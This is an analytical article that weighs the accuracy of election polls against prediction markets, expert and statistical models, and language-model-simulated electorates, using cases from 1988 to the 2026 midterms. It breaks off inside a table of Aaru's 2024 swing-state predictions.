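| 1988 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 1992 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 1996 | 7 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| 2000 | 17 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| 2004 | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| All five | 53 of 78 | 52 of 78 |

(Last five days of each campaign.)

Single polls in those five days missed by 1.62 points of vote share on average, and the market missed by 1.11. The market was closer than the poll in 53 of 78 comparisons, for which Berg and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.001. That p-value treats the 78 polls as independent, but all the polls in one year are compared with the same result and nearly the same market price. If the comparisons within an election had a correlation of 0.2, the 78 polls would carry only about as much information as 15 independent ones, and the market would have won about ten of those. Chance alone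 would produce ten or more wins out of 15 about 15% of the time.

Counting elections gives a similar result. The market beat most single polls in all five elections (two-sided p = 0.06). In four of them, it beat the five-poll average most of the time (p = 0.38; Clopper–Pearson interval for four out of five, 28% to 99.5%). In 2004, which had the most polls to average, the average did better than the market.

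The market's record is weaker over a longer list of elections. Levine's *The Iowa political futures market* cites an earlier paper by Berg and others in which the market beat the polls in 9 of 15 elections. Its average error was about 1.5 points, against about 2 for the polls. The interval for that win rate is 32% to 84%.

Much of the market's reputation also comes from presidential races, where its election-eve vote shares were off by 1.33 points. They were off by 3.43 points in 14 markets on other American elections and by 2.12 points in 30 markets abroad. The error abroad is about the same as the 2.0 points that Jennings and Wlezien found for final-week polling averages, although the two sets of elections differ.

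### Adjusting the polls for time

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, accept that the market beats a naive reading of the polls. Their objection is that a poll in June measures preferences in June, while a price in June is a forecast for November. Early leads usually shrink, and anyone who knows this can correct for it. They therefore turned the latest polls on each day into a projection:

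V̂ = α + βP

Here P is the incumbent party's two-party share in the polls, minus 50, and V̂ is its projected share of the vote, also minus 50. They estimated α and β separately for each of the last 200 days of the campaign, using only elections from 1952 up to the one before the election being forecast. β rises from just under 0.4 at 200 days out to about 0.8 on election eve. If β is 0.4 and α is left out, a president who polls 60% in the spring has a projected share of 54%.

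The table shows how far each method missed the two-party share, averaged over all the days that the market was open.

| Election | Market | Latest polls, unadjusted | Latest polls, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 |
| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| Average of the five | 2.47 | 4.51 | 2.16 |

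The market's advantage over unadjusted polls averages 2.0 points and is statistically significant in a paired t test that treats each election as one observation (95% interval 0.3 to 3.8). When the polls are converted into projections, they outperform the market by 0.3 points, with an interval from 1.5 points in the polls' favour to 0.8 in the market's. Erikson and Wlezien report a p-value below 0.0001 for a smoothed version of the projection, but that test treats each day as a separate observation. They note in a footnote that their inferences rest on "only five elections".

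Berg and colleagues left the polls unadjusted because forecasters did not agree on how to adjust them, the public sees unadjusted figures, and markets might be most useful for questions that have no polling history. Those are fair reasons for studying raw polls, but they don't make a June poll a forecast. Erikson and Wlezien's projection, built from half a century of results, is a simple statistical model rather than just a poll. Their result is therefore better read as a draw between a model and a market, though the model is a backtest and the market prices were live.

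The dispute matters less for final polls because the market's prices moved into line with the projections in the last month. The market did worst against the projections early in the campaign, when traders were supposed to have the most to add.

Erikson and Wlezien also examined Iowa's winner-take-all markets on the popular vote. They converted their projections into probabilities and found them closer to the outcome than the market price on 87% of days. The projections were also closer on average in all four elections from 1992 to 2004, a result with a p-value of 0.13. They did better mostly because they were more confident. In 1996, for example, they gave Bill Clinton a near-certain chance of winning long before the market did. Four elections are too few to show whether that confidence was justified or lucky. Berg and Rietz (2019), in *Longshots, overconfidence and efficiency on the Iowa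 Electronic Market*, explain that probabilities have to be compared with how often events happen, not with individual outcomes.

Both sides wanted more data. Gelman (2008) published an exchange in which the economist Justin Wolfers described a friendly bet with Erikson on whether the result would hold up with about 100 state markets from 2004 and 2008 "rather than four". Wolfers expected the markets to win. But those 100 markets would come from only two election nights. If results from the same election had a correlation of 0.2, the 100 markets would provide about as much information as nine independent races.

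Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, compared polls and betting-market prices from the 2008 elections after correcting both for known biases. The corrected prices gave more accurate probabilities early in the campaign and in races that were still uncertain. This is evidence for markets, but it comes from a single election night and mainly concerns the period before the final polls. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, found that betting markets predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polling began than they have since, which is hard to explain if traders improve on the polls by adding their own information.

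### Counting polls, prices and trades

*Forecasting Elections* (Vaughan Williams and Reade, 2016) assembles a much larger dataset and calculates how often each source had the eventual winner ahead during roughly the last year before an election.

| Source | Winner ahead | What each observation is |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | 71.0% | A poll |
| Iowa, winner-take-all | 79.8% | A daily price |
| Iowa, vote-share | 83.5% | A daily price |
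| Intrade | 84.0% | Mostly a single trade |
| Betfair | 85.5% | A price |
| Experts | 93% | One expert's forecast |
| Economic model | 57% | A forecast (8 of 14) |

(Intrade and Betfair were commercial betting exchanges.)

Markets and experts scored better than the polls, but the rates partly reflect how easy each source's races were, because the sources did not cover the same elections. The polls came from 394 contests, including party primaries and races for governor and the House. The Iowa prices covered 38, many of them on the presidency or on which party would control Congress, and the experts forecast only three presidential elections. Vaughan Williams and Reade acknowledge that the 2008 presidential election is essentially the only contest for which they have comparable data on polls and all three markets. They chose instead to score each source on everything available.

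Betfair prices had the right favourite 99.8% of the time for the 2008 presidential election, but this counts as only one correct call because it was one election. Even if the experts' majority was right in all three of their elections, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy would start at 29%. The economic model picked eight of 14 winners correctly, which gives an interval of 29% to 82%.

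For presidential elections alone, whether Iowa's prices beat the polls depends on the type of contract. Its vote-share prices had the winner of the popular vote ahead 85.2% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the polls and 72.3% for its winner-take-all prices. The study scores individual polls and leaves out averages. In the last three weeks before an election the sources were much closer together, although Betfair still did significantly better than the polls by the study's test, which treats every price as separate evidence.

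### The markets of 2024

Prediction markets gained much of their current reputation from Donald Trump's victory in 2024. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) contrasts forecasts of a very close race with the 58% chance of winning that Polymarket, a large betting site, gave Trump. His victory was 1.16 times as likely under a 58% forecast as under a 50% one, so a reader who had considered the two forecasts equally credible before the election should have been 54% confident in Polymarket's afterward.

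*Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (2025) concludes that Polymarket outperformed polling in 2024, particularly in the swing states. Tangle's *Lessons from the election you could bet on* similarly finds that Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, did better than the polls in seven out of eight key races. That result has a p-value of 0.07 if the races are independent, but Trump swept the swing states, so any market that rated his chances slightly higher than the polls did would have beaten the polls in most of the races.

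The exception on Tangle's list is Michigan, where Kalshi's traders favored Harris more strongly than the polls did. That conflicts with a popular claim, repeated in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026), that Polymarket and Kalshi both forecast every state correctly in 2024. The two accounts may use prices from different times, which is a good reason to state when a price was recorded as well as its source.

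The Iowa market did worse. On 29 September 2024, five weeks before the election, its thinly traded vote-share contracts implied a Democratic lead of 9 points. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points.

Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025) found that, among more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign, 93% of PredictIt's, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's predicted the outcome better than chance. The gaps partly reflect what people were betting on. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Kalshi and especially Polymarket also offered bets on matters like whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and those markets were the least accurate. After adjustment for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket did not differ significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt remained ahead. Heavier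 trading did not make a market more accurate.

These percentages aren't compared with polls, so they can't show whether markets beat polls. The evidence on how well the markets processed information is stronger. Prices for the same presidential contract differed between exchanges, and the prices of a Harris contract and a Trump contract should have added up to a dollar but didn't on 62 of the last 65 days.

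Saiegh argues in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* that models based on polls underestimated Trump's chances, prediction markets tended to overestimate them, and prices of stock-market options did best. But one election result can't show what his chances were.

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) report a better-designed study in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*. They compare three statistical models with a prediction market on the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. They reject the usual average of daily Brier scores because it can reward a faulty model. For example, a model may overreact to a party convention, so its probability for one candidate jumps and then predictably falls back. If that candidate wins, the days of overreaction improve the model's score.

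Sethi and colleagues instead imagine a trader who bets on the market using a model's forecasts. If the trader makes money, the model had information that the market price did not reflect. All three models failed this test on the presidency, but some beat the market convincingly in less prominent races, which is plausible because fewer people were looking for mistakes in those prices. However, all 41 contests were decided on one night, and the test did not include the polls.

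### When markets and polls miss together

Brazil's October 2026 presidential election shows how closely traders can follow the polls. Before the first round, the polls had Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ahead of Flávio Bolsonaro, and as voting ended traders gave Lula a 68% to 69% chance of finishing first. Bolsonaro finished 2.0 points ahead of him as a share of their combined vote. The final runoff polls had Bolsonaro ahead by 1.6 points, but Lula won by 3.6. Coelho (2026), in *Reading the Count*, calls this 5.2-point error the largest poll miss in the seven runoffs since 2002.

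The markets did no better. From 8 to 24 October they gave Lula about an 18% chance. Coelho averaged 193 runoff polls and, allowing for a typical shared error of 3 points, gave him 29%. Other allowances for past polling errors gave between 16% and 39%, so the markets were near the low end of the range the polls supported. The markets' Brier score for the runoff was about 0.67, worse than the 0.50 for the 29% forecast.

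Both the markets and the polls therefore favoured the wrong candidate in both rounds, so neither round shows which is better at calling winners. But the two rounds do show that a market with millions of dollars at stake can inherit an error from the polls. (Most of Coelho's paper is about trading during the count, when the markets were slow to recognise Lula's win in the runoff and quick to recognise Bolsonaro's lead in the first round.)

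Similarly, polls for the 2026 Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin predicted an easy win for Francesca Hong, and Kalshi and Polymarket both put her chances at about 95%. She lost to David Crowley by less than half a percentage point. In two other market failures that Grigera Naón lists from that year, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles and a congressman in Kentucky each had about a 75% chance of winning and lost.

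Kalshi's founders replied, correctly, that a 5% chance is not zero. Candidates given a 95% chance of winning should lose one time in 20. A list of the failures can't show whether they lose more often than that, because it leaves out the favourites who won.

### Experts, citizens and combined forecasts

Political scientists know the research on how polls go wrong, so they might improve on them. *Predicting elections* (Graefe, 2018) tested this with 452 forecasts that a panel of experts made for PollyVote before the four US presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. It compared each forecast with RealClearPolitics' polling average from the same day, avoiding the mismatched dates of many other comparisons. But many of the forecasts were made months before the vote, so most of the polling averages were not final polls.

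| Forecast | MAE in two-party share |
|---|---|
| Polling average | 1.5 points |
| Typical expert | 1.6 points |
| Fundamentals | 3.2 points |
| Polls and expert combined | 1.4 points |
| Polls, expert and fundamentals combined | 1.2 points |

In 62% of cases, an expert's forecast differed from the polling average in the direction of the actual result. But 18% of all forecasts overshot the result by so much that they were further from it than the polls were. Together with the forecasts that moved in the wrong direction, this left 56% of expert forecasts less accurate than the polling average.

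The experts did better than the polls in 2008 and worse in 2004, and the gaps in 2012 and 2016 were small. These results don't show whether experts or polls are more accurate. The overall averages also mostly reflect 2012 and 2016, which supplied 324 of the 452 forecasts.

The three-way combination had the best result in the table, even though it includes the fundamentals, its least accurate part. If the polls are 2 points too high and the fundamentals 4 points too low, their average is only 1 point too low. In general, the average of two forecasts is more accurate than the better one if the result lies between them and the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

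The combination beat both the polls and the typical expert in 2004 and 2016, the two years when the fundamentals erred in the opposite direction from both, so the errors partly offset each other. In 2008 and 2012 all three erred the same way, which left less to cancel. Combining forecasts is sound practice, but this mix's 0.3-point advantage over the polls in the table is uncertain. Even if the difference between the combination's error and the polls' error varied by only half a point from one election to the next, establishing an advantage of that size would take more than 20 presidential elections.

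PollyVote's combined forecast was less accurate than the final polls in 2016. *How Accurate Were the Political Science Forecasts of the 2016 Presidential Election?* (Sabato's Crystal Ball, 2016) reports that PollyVote had Hillary Clinton on 52.5% of the two-party vote on election day, while the final RealClearPolitics average had her on 51.8%. A week after the election she had 50.5%, so PollyVote was 2.0 points too high and the polls were 1.3 points too high. Her final share was about 51.1%, which reduced the errors to 1.4 and 0.7 points.

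The same article scores ten forecasts that political scientists made at least two months before the vote. Measured against the early vote count, five were closer than the final polls, two were about as close and three were further away. The article's author had produced two of the five closer forecasts. Matching the final polls months ahead is an achievement, but all ten forecasts were for the same election. Counting the late votes almost halved the polls' error, which made the polls harder to beat.

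Rothschild and Wolfers found that asking ordinary citizens who will win works better than asking how they will vote. But they compared it with the voting question in the same survey, which is easier to beat than an average of many final polls. Respondents who have seen the latest polls may also repeat them, so a correct answer does not require independent knowledge.

### Statistical models and the polls of 2020

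Hill's scorecard for *Significance* magazine is one of the few comparisons that score polls and models on the same scale. In 2020, 87 organisations had national polls. Hill used the same five pollsters as an earlier scorecard for 2016, to avoid choosing polls after the fact. Joe Biden won 52.2% of the two-party vote.

| Forecast or poll | Biden's two-party share | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News/*Washington Post* | 56.3% | 4.1 |
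| CNN | 56.3% | 4.1 |
| NBC News | 55.3% | 3.1 |
| Rasmussen | 50.5% | 1.7 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 53.6% | 1.4 |
| Average of the five polls | 54.4% | 2.2 |
| Erikson and Wlezien's model | 55.0% | 2.8 |
| Enns and Lagodny's model | 54.5% | 2.3 |
| FiveThirtyEight's model | 54.3% | 2.1 |

Averaging the five polls gives an error of 2.2 points, which is smaller than the models' average miss of 2.4 and practically the same as FiveThirtyEight's. Hill's summary gives a higher figure for the polls, 2.9 points, because it measures each poll's miss separately and then averages the misses. Averaging the polls first reduces the error because Rasmussen's poll, the only one that understated Biden, pulls the average back towards the result.

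The models deserve some credit for being early, since Enns and Lagodny published in August and the FiveThirtyEight figure dates from mid-October. But this is a limited test of accuracy, because it covers only one election, and every model and four of the five polls erred in the same direction.

In the 2020 Electoral College, a simple count of poll leaders came closer than the best-known model. RealClearPolitics gave each state to the candidate ahead in its polling average, which put Biden at 319 electoral votes. FiveThirtyEight forecast 348, and he won 306. This is a single result, and a few close states could have made FiveThirtyEight's forecast the more accurate one, since Florida alone had 29 electoral votes.

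Other evidence on models doesn't compare them with the final polls. Lambert's figures for FiveThirtyEight in 2016 and 2020 don't include a polling average for comparison. Grimmer and colleagues compare fundamentals-based models with poll-based ones, and their data from four elections can't show which kind is more accurate.

### The midterms of November 2026

Two days after the 2026 midterms, Morris graded his own site's forecast, FiftyPlusOne, against seven rival forecasters and the prediction markets. He ranked it second across six measures, behind Silver Bulletin. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the table shows the final forecasts for control.

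| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score | Chance of a Democratic Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

FiftyPlusOne's House score is about five times better than the runner-up's, but both scores are based on a single outcome. The Democrats' victory was only 1.02 times as likely under a 98% forecast as under a 96% one. If 96% had been the true probability, FiftyPlusOne would still have scored better than Silver Bulletin 96 times out of 100. Morris himself says that very small differences in modelling could have given any of these outlets the best score.

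The Senate forecasts were further apart. *The Economist* gave each party about an even chance of controlling the chamber, so the result was about 1.6 times as likely under Silver Bulletin's forecast. That is still weak evidence that Silver Bulletin's forecast was better, and the two chambers aren't separate tests, because a national swing large enough to give Democrats 255 to 260 House seats also helped them in the Senate.

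Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on all 95 days from 1 August. It also beat Polymarket on all 95 days for the Senate and on 93 for the House. But the daily comparisons for each chamber all depend on the same single outcome. A reader who bet on the forecast would have made money, as Morris says, but so would anyone who bought Democratic contracts and held them.

Scores for individual races should be more informative. In Senate races, FiftyPlusOne did better than Kalshi on 94 of the 95 days and better than Polymarket on 92. In House races, the markets were slightly ahead for much of the summer, but FiftyPlusOne caught up in the autumn. These scores use more than one outcome, but they cover the same races every day, and slightly more optimism about the Democrats everywhere would have been enough to lead on nearly every day. The grader also had a stake in the result. Call the Map's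 prediction game covered more races, but a competitor ran that too, and it compared the site's forecast with its readers' entries, not with the polls.

Morris's ranking doesn't include the polls either. They had Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, so they favored the same winner as every model and market on his list. In the Senate, the polls did well without any model. Stevenson reported only one race, South Carolina, where the wrong candidate led RealClearPolling's final average, and Iowa was tied. If there were no other misses or ties, counting the poll leaders would have given Democrats 54 of their eventual 56 seats. That was enough for a majority, which *The Economist*'s model gave no better than an even chance.

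## Have AI-simulated voters beaten the polls?

The published comparisons don't show that AI-simulated voters beat the polls. In a study of five past South Korean elections, the simulation's average error was about the same as that of the final polls, but the polls got two more winners right. In the best test on elections that had not yet happened, which covered 14 US Senate races in 2026, simulated voters did somewhat worse than polling averages from the same date.

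### How a simulated electorate works

Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, describes a typical system in detail. It simulates South Korean elections with 5,000 artificial voters, in four steps:

1. Draw the voters from census data. Kang samples from about 794,000 census records, so each voter has a realistic combination of age, sex, province, education and marital status.
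2. Give each voter political views. A long-running social survey shows how often people of a given age, sex, region and education call themselves progressive, moderate or conservative, and the program assigns these labels at the same rates. Kang then adjusts the totals to match Gallup Korea's long-term figures of 26% conservative, 48% moderate and 26% progressive.
3. Send each profile to a language model, with a description of the candidates and the political situation, and ask how that person would vote. Kang mainly uses Qwen3, a Chinese model.
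4. Add up the answers.

A run costs about 25 cents, while Kang puts a professional telephone poll at $50,000 or more.

Some systems ask for probabilities instead of a single choice. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, ask how likely each person is to vote at all, and how likely a voter like that is to choose each party. Party p's share is then

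V̂ₚ = Σᵢ P(i votes) × P(i chooses p) ÷ Σᵢ P(i votes)

Suppose 1,000 simulated voters each have a 60% chance of choosing Ames. If the model assigns each voter the likelier choice, Ames gets all 1,000 votes. Adding the probabilities instead gives Ames an expected 600 votes, or 60%.

Turnout is as hard to simulate as it is to poll. GPT-4.1-nano, one of the four models Neruda and colleagues tried, gave 61% of its simulated people no chance of voting. In Kang's simulations of parliamentary elections, over 90% voted, compared with actual turnout of about two-thirds.

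These systems still depend on surveys of real people. Kang's political labels come from surveys, and Neruda and colleagues built their profiles from 3,880 Czech survey respondents. Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls* argues that a synthetic sample is a model, not a poll, because it collects no new data. That seems right, so simulated voters should be judged like any other model, by whether they improve on the polls, which anyone can copy.

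A large simulated sample can also look far more precise than it is. Kang calculated 95% intervals for the presidential candidates' vote shares by resampling the 5,000 simulated voters, and only one of the ten intervals contained the actual result. Moon Jae-in's interval in 2017 ran from 70.0% to 72.5%, but he got 41.1%. Simulating more voters would have narrowed the interval without moving it closer to 41.1%.

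### Five Korean elections

Kang compares the system with round figures for polls, which are said to get about 90% of presidential winners right and to miss by 2 to 3 points. The paper also reports the errors of final polls for the same five elections, so the system and the polls can be compared race by race. The last column adds the error of a simple baseline that gives each of the two main parties exactly 50% every time.

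| Election | Final polls' MAE | Simulation's MAE | Did the simulation call the winner? | MAE of a 50–50 guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential | 1.9 | 13.3 | Yes | 13.9 |
| 2020 general | 9.2 | 5.3 | No | 4.4 |
| 2022 presidential | 1.9 | 2.1 | Yes | 2.0 |
| 2024 general | 10.0 | 4.4 | No | 2.8 |
| 2025 presidential | 7.3 | 7.1 | Yes | 4.7 |
| Average or total | 6.1 | 6.5 | 3 of 5 | 5.5 |

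(All errors are per candidate or party. The 50–50 guess is scored on the two main parties in the general elections and on the two simulated candidates in 2025.)

The final polls had the right winner in all five elections and the simulation in three, a difference that gives a p-value of 0.5 on McNemar's exact test. The polls' vote-share error was 0.4 points smaller on average, but the paired t interval runs from 8.6 points in the polls' favour to 7.9 in the simulation's. Five elections can't show which is more accurate when the errors vary this much.

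The 50–50 guess had a lower average error than either of them, which suggests something is wrong with the measure. The most likely problem is undecided voters. Kang doesn't name the polls or explain how they handled undecided respondents, but errors of 9 or 10 points per party are strange for polls that had the right party ahead. In 2024 the Democratic Party won by 50.5% to 45.0%. A poll with the parties on 40% and 35% and a quarter of respondents undecided would miss each share by about 10 points but the margin by only half a point. If that happened, the simulation's advantage in the two general elections comes from the scoring, and the polls would be well ahead over all five elections.

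The simulation called all three presidential elections correctly (interval 29% to 100%) but neither of the two general elections (0% to 84%), even though its MAE was larger in the presidential elections (7.5 points) than in the general elections (4.9). Kang's explanation is that presidential candidates are individuals with known records, while the simulated voters in general elections had only party labels to choose from.

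Chance alone would produce this split one time in ten (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.10), because three correct calls can fall among five elections in ten ways and only one puts all three in the presidential elections. This is the lowest p-value possible with three elections of one type and two of the other.

Results from other language models make Kang's explanation less likely. EXAONE, from the Korean company LG, and DeepSeek-R1 each predicted the winner correctly in both general elections and two of the three presidential ones. Llama was correct in two presidential elections and one general election. The split between presidential and general elections seems specific to Qwen3.

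Qwen3 had the right winner in the 2017 and 2025 presidential elections partly because it exaggerated the winner's support. It gave Moon a 44-point lead in 2017, when he won by 17, and Lee Jae-myung a 23-point lead in 2025, when he won by 8. EXAONE erred in the opposite direction in 2025, giving Lee's conservative opponent 58.4% of the vote when he got 41.2%. The average of all four models' forecasts had the right winner in four of the five elections and an MAE of 6.1 points, the same as the polls.

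### How much does the elaborate profile add?

Kang also tested a bare prompt, which gave the model a person's demographic traits and told it to choose a candidate as a Korean voter. Across five elections and two models, Qwen3 and EXAONE, the bare prompt and the full system each called seven of ten winners correctly. The bare prompt's MAE was 36.8 points, compared with 7.1 for the full system.

The bare prompt called this many winners correctly because it usually predicted a landslide for the Democratic Party, which won four of the five elections. Always picking that party would have scored eight out of ten, better than either version. The full system and the bare prompt disagreed in four cases and each was right in two, so their winner calls are no reason to prefer the full system, although its vote-share predictions were much more accurate.

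Part of that improvement comes directly from the prompt. In early trials, 97% of the moderate voters chose the progressive candidate. Kang then rewrote the prompt to say that moderates have voted for both sides and are about equally likely to choose either. A simulation with as many conservatives as progressives, and moderates told to be balanced, will tend to predict a close race. Kang's best result was for the 2022 election, which was decided by 0.7 points.

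The wording of the scenario matters just as much. In 2017 the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo won 21.4% of the vote, but the simulation gave him 0.9%. Kang then moved Ahn to the top of the candidate list, described his promises more fully and presented the election as a three-way contest. Ahn's simulated share rose to 18.8%, and the MAE fell from 13.3 points to 5.1. Using the new scenario would reduce the five-election average from 6.5 points to 4.8, below the polls' 6.1. The new scenario used only information that was public before the vote, but Kang wrote it knowing that the first version had badly understated Ahn's share.

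The system's results for smaller areas also need to be compared with a baseline. Kang simulated 244 parliamentary districts in 2024 and called the winner correctly in 165, or 68%. Always picking the Democratic Party would have been right in 155, or 64%. In the 17 contests for governor and mayor in 2022, the four models called between 8 and 15 correctly, and always picking the conservative party would have been right in 12. Kang writes in the abstract that the simulation identified the dominant party in those contests, but only two of the four models did, and Qwen3 wasn't one of them.

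Neruda and colleagues found that their GPT-4o models' errors for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election were within the range of errors in polling agencies' late estimates. Like Kang's, this test was a backtest. The models' training data ran to October 2023, so it could have included the election result.

### Fourteen Senate races in 2026

Verasight avoided that problem by finalizing its simulated results five weeks before the 2026 midterms. For each of 14 competitive Senate races, it drew 1,000 profiles from a detailed breakdown of the state's population, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and the Pew Research Center's 2026 party identification figures. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated the probability that each person would vote for each candidate. Verasight then checked the simulated totals and polling averages from the same date against the votes counted by 5 November.

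| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Bias towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing the bias | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| 95% interval for the winner-call rate | 35–87% | 42–92% |

The winner calls can't separate the two methods, because a one-race lead always gives a p-value of 1 on McNemar's exact test.

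The third row of the table uses the fact that the squared RMSE is the squared bias plus the squared spread of the errors around it:

spread = √(RMSE² − bias²)

With the average lean removed, the errors have a spread of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or 6.0 points, for the simulated voters and 5.1 for the polls. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error therefore comes from the simulation's larger lean towards Republicans. A lean that affects all 14 races on one night is closer to one observation than to 14. Chance could also easily explain the difference in spread. Over 14 independent races, spreads of 6.0 and 5.1 would differ significantly only if the two sets of errors had a correlation above about 0.97.

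The polls did better on every measure in the table, but the test doesn't show that they would do so again. It is evidence against the claim that simulated voters are already more accurate than polls, because the simulation used a recent model and had the previous result to build on.

Final polls had five more weeks of information than these polls, and the best of them were much more accurate in the tightest races. Calculated from Stevenson's figures for six toss-up Senate races, the RMSE was 2.8 points for the last NYT/Siena polls and 3.1 for AtlasIntel's. This is only a rough guide to what simulated voters would have to beat, because those two were the most accurate of five pollsters and the races are not the same set as Verasight's. Late polls also kept much of the bias. Every miss of more than 5 points in Stevenson's analysis understated the Democrat.

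Verasight has an interest in the outcome because it sells surveys of real people. In a separate post, it advertises that final national polls using its data came within about 2 points of the 2026 House vote, while the polling averages missed by more than 4. Verasight also built the simulation that lost, and a company that sells synthetic respondents might have built a better one. But Verasight froze the simulated results before anyone knew the outcome, which limits how much its interest could have influenced them.

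Verasight's choice of elections may even have favoured the simulation. It argued in an earlier study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, that language models do worst on new questions because they can't draw on thousands of published polls about them. Voting is one of the most heavily polled subjects.

### Groups of voters

A simulated electorate can be roughly right overall but wrong about the groups within it. When Verasight compared its simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll, the simulation usually got the direction of demographic differences right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. The largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

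Kang found the same weakness among young Koreans. In the 2022 exit poll, support for the conservative Yoon Suk Yeol was 24.9 points higher among men in their twenties than among women of the same age. In the two best simulations the gap was only 6 to 7 points.

Smith reports the opposite problem in opinion surveys, where simulated respondents exaggerated group differences. How a system collects answers may explain some of this. Asking for each person's single most likely answer can make a group look unanimous, while Verasight's method of averaging probabilities preserves some disagreement. That can't be the whole explanation, because Kang's simulated voters each made a single choice and still showed too small a gap.

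### The national House vote in 2026

Jonaitis and colleagues gave their simulated Americans invented life stories, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. In their single weekly wave, the Democrats led the 2026 House vote by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. They described leftward bias as a persistent problem for the method.

The result fell almost exactly halfway between the simulation and the polling average. If the Democrats' final lead is about 14 points, as Morris expects, the simulation was 4.7 points too high and the polling average 5.3 points too low, so the simulation was slightly closer. If the lead is about 13 points, as Rothschild projects, the polling average was closer. The two methods tie at 13.7 points, so the last ballots counted could determine which was closer.

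That shows simulated voters have no consistent lean that a forecaster could subtract, though it isn't evidence of skill on either side. In the same election, Verasight's simulation was too Republican by 5.7 points in the Senate races, while this one was too Democratic by about 5 points in the national House vote.

### Reading real people's posts

A different approach starts with real people and uses AI to infer how they will vote. *PoSSUM* (Cerina, 2025) applied it to the 2024 US presidential election using accounts on the social network X. The program searched for recent posts about the candidates, and about other trending topics to reach people less interested in politics. It discarded accounts that did not seem to belong to real Americans or that came from groups it had already sampled enough. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read each remaining user's profile, picture and posts and estimated their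 age, sex, past vote and current preference.

X users are not typical voters, so Cerina corrected the sample with multilevel regression and post-stratification. This method estimates how each type of person will vote, then weights the estimates by how many such people live in each state. *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026) describes a similar method for accounts sampled before the 2020 election.

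The approach answers part of Silver Bulletin's objection, because the posts are new information about real people. Cerina published five such polls during the 2024 campaign. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have included the result. The final poll, from 17 to 26 October, used 1,054 people and called 50 of the 51 contests correctly. It gave Donald Trump a 65% chance of winning.

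That is the best published record of winner calls for this kind of system, ahead of the 46 and 47 that the two ElectionSim models got right in their backtest. But picking the party that won each contest in 2020 gets 45 right. If PoSSUM's single miss was in one of the six states that changed hands, it disagreed with this rule in five states and was right in all of them (p = 0.06). If the miss was elsewhere, they disagreed in seven states and PoSSUM was right in six (p = 0.13). Both p-values treat the states as independent, although all six moved to Trump in the same election. PoSSUM also had the information this rule uses, since its prompts included the 2020 vote in the user's state.

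To show that it called winners better than the final polls, PoSSUM would have needed at least six states where it was right and they were wrong, and only seven states were seriously contested. Cerina also reports that PoSSUM had less state-level bias than most established pollsters. This compares PoSSUM with individual firms, not their average, and any method that happened to favor Trump more than the polls did would have done well on it in 2024.

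### Aaru's published predictions

The best-known commercial claims come from Aaru, an American startup that simulates populations for companies. *No need to poll humans, bots will do* (Albergotti) reports that Aaru predicted a 2024 Democratic House primary in New York to within 371 votes. *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that its simulation of the New York mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Journalists reported both claims after the elections, without comparing either to the final polls. Aaru has not disclosed how its system is built, and investors have valued it at up to $1 billion, which gives it strong reasons to publicise its successes.

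On the eve of the 2024 election, *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024) did publish one set of predictions, Aaru's probabilities for seven swing states and three Senate races.

| Contest | Aaru's favourite | Stated chance | Did the favourite win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump | 73.3% | Yes |
| North Carolina | Trump | 62.1% | Yes |
| Georgia | Trump | 61.8% | Yes |
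| Michigan | Harris | 63.3% | No |
| Nevada | Harris | 53.4% | No |
| Pennsylvania | Harris | 52.4% | No |
| Wisconsin | Harris | 50.9% | No |
| Montana Senate | Sheehy | 92.5% | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Fischer | 93.6% | Yes |
| Ohio Senate | Brown | 54.2% | No |

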